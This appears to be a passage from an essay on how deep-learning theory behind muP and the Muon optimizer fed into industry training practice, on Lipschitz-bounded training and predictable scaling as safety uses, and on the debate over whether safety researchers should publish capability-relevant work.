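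Correcting one setting at a time might not have revealed the answer either. In a transformer experiment in *Tensor Programs V*, wide models in the standard set-up, even at their best learning rate, did worse than muP models of the same width. Kalra and Barkeshli found that the learning rate for the word vectors matters most. Their search also started from the theory, since it began with the differences between muP and the standard set-up, although the finding sounds like one a developer could make by chance.

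Even if Kosson and colleagues are right that muP works mostly for another reason, its rules came from Yang and Hu's analysis. Muon depended on *Old Optimizer, New Norm* but much less on the theory of wide networks (see the previous section).

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists hyperparameter transfer and Muon among the practical uses that theory already has. Simon co-authored the spectral-condition paper and so has some stake in this claim. Yet the 2026 paper also lists why Adam and Muon beat simpler optimizers as an open problem, and says that people still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error. The theory suggested a good update step without explaining why it works, which is enough for the argument about spillovers.

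### Who adopted the methods, and what they gained

| | muP | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| What the theory supplied | A rule for scaling learning rates and initial weights with width | A direction for the step and a fast way to compute it |
| Kind of gain | Cheaper tuning, more reliable settings | Less compute for the same loss |
| From theory to use by developers | Two to three years (2020 paper to Cerebras-GPT) | Ten months (*Old Optimizer, New Norm* to Kimi K2) |
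| Confirmed users | Cerebras, Falcon-H1, Cohere's Command A | Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI, DeepSeek |
| How openly | Rules and code are public, but there are only hints about OpenAI, Meta and xAI | Code and many training recipes are public, but use by closed developers is unknown |

The time lag depends on which paper we count from. Kimi K2 came ten months after *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, 21 months after the spectral condition, almost five years after Yang and Hu's paper on feature learning, and about ten years after spectral descent. The ten months matter most for a decision about publishing. Early papers in such a line are too abstract for anyone to predict their use, and by the time a paper contains something a developer can run, there is little time left to react.

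OpenAI may have used muP earlier and at a larger scale than any confirmed user. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a large effort to build optimization methods that behave predictably at different scales, because extensive tuning at full size was not feasible. muP addresses this problem. But OpenAI withheld the training method, citing competition and safety, so the evidence, including the citation mentioned earlier, is circumstantial.

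The third premise therefore holds for Muon among developers of open-weight models, but remains unresolved for the leading closed models. However, Moonshot and DeepSeek replaced the factor √(fan-out/fan-in), so the largest known Muon runs contain almost nothing specific to feature-learning theory.

In muP's largest published test, tuning took 7% as much compute as the final run. At that rate, tuning for a $200 million run would cost $14 million. Using muP saves most of a run if the developer would otherwise have copied settings from a small model and the large one had diverged, but it may save nothing if the developer already has a well-fitted learning-rate formula, judging by the comparison by Zhou and colleagues.

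Muon's speedup of 1.4 is worth tens of millions of dollars on a run of that size, which is a material sum for a company. For the pace of AI as a whole, it is a one-time gain equivalent to about five months of growth in spending.

### From training theory to safety research

muP and Muon are in this discussion because they succeeded, so they can't show how often theory leads to better training. The Tensor Programs series needed six theoretical papers before its first major practical payoff. Simon and colleagues concede that theory plays little role in the everyday practice of deep learning. They advise newcomers to value understanding over record performance, and they warn that an engineering benefit tacked on to a scientific paper usually dilutes the science without affecting practice.

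A low success rate is only partly reassuring. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, which discusses one suspected spillover, points out that when so few advances last, each case provides little evidence, yet a single success could have a very large effect. A series of harmless papers is therefore weak evidence that the next one will be harmless.

Anyone making the argument also has to specify which safety research it covers. Simon and colleagues compare the theory of training to physics, and they compare mechanistic interpretability, which reverse-engineers trained networks, to biology. But some work with roots in the interpretability community is also a theory of training. For example, researchers in developmental interpretability use singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, to study training as a series of phase transitions. Simon and colleagues think these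 researchers are seeking the same kind of theory as they are, so muP is a fair precedent for that research.

muP and Muon are a weaker precedent for the study of finished models. Training theory deals with learning rates, initial weights and steps, which developers already have to choose, so they can apply a correct result almost directly. If researchers discover how a trained model completes a repeated phrase, somebody still has to invent an architecture or training method that uses the discovery.

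Sources disagree about the record of such inventions. H3, a language-model architecture, alarmed some safety researchers because it seemed to be a capability advance that came from interpretability. According to *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, this helped prompt the debate over publishing described below. The commenter knew of other cases where inventors credited interpretability, but of none that had contributed to the best models. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues instead that long study of attention, including its unusually large values and the tokens that absorb most of it, has led to many fundamental improvements. Part of the disagreement is over definitions, since many of those analyses were informal and mixed with intuition and trial and error. If they count as interpretability, then studying finished models has also contributed to capabilities,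 though less directly than muP did.

### Limiting a network's sensitivity

The mathematics behind Muon also has uses in safety. A network has a Lipschitz bound K if a change in its input never changes its output by more than K times as much:

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ K·‖x₁ − x₂‖

For a single weight matrix, the smallest possible K is its spectral norm. For a chain of layers, the bounds multiply, like the sensitivities in the modular norm. If K is small, an attacker who alters an image slightly can change the output only slightly.

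In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025), Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, including Bernstein, enforced such a bound throughout training. They list robot control, privacy and AI safety protocols among the possible applications.

Muon makes this easier because the largest possible spectral norm of each step is known in advance, if the orthogonalizing polynomial never exceeds 1. After each step, one of their methods replaces every singular value x of the weights by

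y = x − α·x³, then y + α·y³

With α = 0.1, this lowers a singular value of 1 to 0.973 but barely changes one of 0.5, which becomes 0.499. Weight decay would shrink both by the same percentage. If a Muon step raises the largest singular value from 1 to 1.03, the correction brings it back to just under 1. The researchers could not guarantee the same for AdamW, because its steps have no fixed spectral norm.

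This worked well on small networks. Newhouse and colleagues compared two networks that both classified 45% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The bound was 15.2 for the network trained with Muon and the correction, and 7,618.8 for the one trained with AdamW and weight decay. When they perturbed 2,000 test images, the network with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy. However, 45% is a modest score on CIFAR-10, where entrants in training-speed contests reach 94% with other networks.

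Language models were much harder. The table shows some of the 145-million-weight transformers that Newhouse and colleagues trained on web text. Accuracy is the share of next tokens predicted correctly.

| Limit on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (speedrun model) | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
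| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |

A bound of 10 is a meaningful guarantee, but enforcing it reduced accuracy by nearly half. Matching the ordinary model required four times as many tokens and a bound too large to give any useful guarantee.

The bound explodes because it multiplies over the layers. In the residual design of Large and colleagues, which the researchers used, one of N blocks with a bound of B multiplies the bound for the whole network by

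1 + (B − 1)/N

If B is 1, the total stays at 1 at any depth. But if weight norms can reach 16, a feed-forward block with two matrices has a bound of about 16 · 16/1.13 = 227, where the 1.13 comes from the nonlinear function. Twenty-four such blocks would multiply the bound by about 10²⁴, and attention adds more.

Real inputs stay far below this worst case. The largest activation in the model with a bound of 10²⁶⁴ was about a thousandth of the speedrun model's. Without normalization layers, the model with limited weights trained stably, while an otherwise similar one without limits diverged. The limits therefore seem to stabilize the network, even though the formal bound is too large to be a useful guarantee. Theorists are also studying this kind of network, for example in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026).

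Even this use could also advance capability. Newhouse and colleagues suggest that small activations could allow cheaper, low-precision training, and that limits on sensitivity could prevent loss spikes in trillion-weight runs like Moonshot's. The safety benefit lags far behind in scale. Muon was training a trillion-weight model the same month this paper appeared, and the paper's largest transformer was about 7,000 times smaller.

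### Predictable training

If small and large models train in the same way, a developer can use the small ones to forecast what the large one will be able to do. muP is one way to achieve this. OpenAI fitted the curve

L = a·Cᵇ + c

to the final loss L of models trained with different amounts of compute C, none of them more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's. The curve predicted GPT-4's loss accurately. OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve certain programming problems, using models with at most a thousandth of its compute.

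OpenAI argues that such forecasts are important for safety because they can inform decisions before a model exists. But GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group of programming problems. On a test called Hindsight Neglect, earlier models did worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Loss can improve smoothly with scale even when some abilities don't, and those may include the abilities that matter most for safety.

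Predictability also makes it less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run. A developer probably couldn't get the safety benefit without also getting this one.

### Whether to publish

*Safety and general capabilities*, a page of an AI safety textbook, recommends that researchers watch how their work affects capabilities and try to speed up progress on safety relative to progress on capabilities. muP and Muon do poorly by that standard. They make training cheaper for everyone, whatever the model is for, and their safety benefits are either small so far or inseparable from their commercial benefits.

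In a LessWrong discussion, *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, one participant made a more pessimistic argument, writing that "it's all one tech tree". They argued that the understanding needed to align a network is also the understanding needed to improve it, just as quantum mechanics was used to build both reactors and bombs. On this view, nobody can tell in advance which insights will help safety more.

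Another participant replied that research rarely gets more out of SGD unless that is its purpose, because the task is hard and many people are already trying. The participant explicitly included statistical learning theory and proofs about machine learning. muP and Muon are a partial counterexample, since mathematical theory contributed to both, but both also needed someone to work on improving training. *Tensor Programs V* tested the theory on real models, and Jordan tuned Muon in speed contests. The weakness in the reply is that readers can do this work even if the theorist had other aims, and theorists can't control how others use their published results.

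Others might have found these methods anyway. In *Project Proposal*, a researcher describes avoiding ambitious capability projects, only to see someone else do each of them soon afterwards. Muon partly fits this pattern because it had predecessors. However, the formula behind its fast iteration was in a textbook for sixteen years before it was used this way, so others won't necessarily apply obscure mathematics soon.

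How much publication mattered depends on how long others would have taken to find the same method. Suppose Muon gives a speedup of 1.4 and someone else would have found it a year later. Publication would then have put developers ahead by the equivalent of about five months of spending growth for that year, and made little difference afterwards. If the discovery had taken someone else five years, the lead would have lasted that long. Publishing therefore has a smaller downside if others would have found the method anyway, but it still has one.

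Participants in the LessWrong discussion also argue for openness, saying that publishing helps interpretability more than capabilities in relative terms because far fewer people work on it. One comment quoted there compares interpretability tools to cars and software libraries, which improved because thousands of people used them and complained. The commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months earlier if everyone could then look inside their models.

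These arguments suit interpretability tools better than optimizers, because most people use interpretability tools to understand a model, while most people use Muon to get a lower loss. Openness still had some value for Muon. Because Jordan published the code, outsiders could test it, and they found much of what is now known about its faults, including its shrinking advantage in some comparisons and its trouble with fine-tuning. If one company had kept Muon to itself, only that company would have had the cost advantage, and fewer people would have checked the method.

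Some participants would prefer to share sensitive results only within a small, trusted group. That might have slowed Muon, since a single draft sent to Jordan prompted the decisive experiments. But Bernstein and Newhouse would have had to see a faster optimizer as a danger, and they were hoping to produce one. Researchers who work on training for safety reasons may be more willing to hold back, but they also have an interest in concluding that their work is harmless. *Project Proposal* expresses a suspicion that colleagues engage in this kind of motivated reasoning, and notes the lack of any known systematic study of the question.
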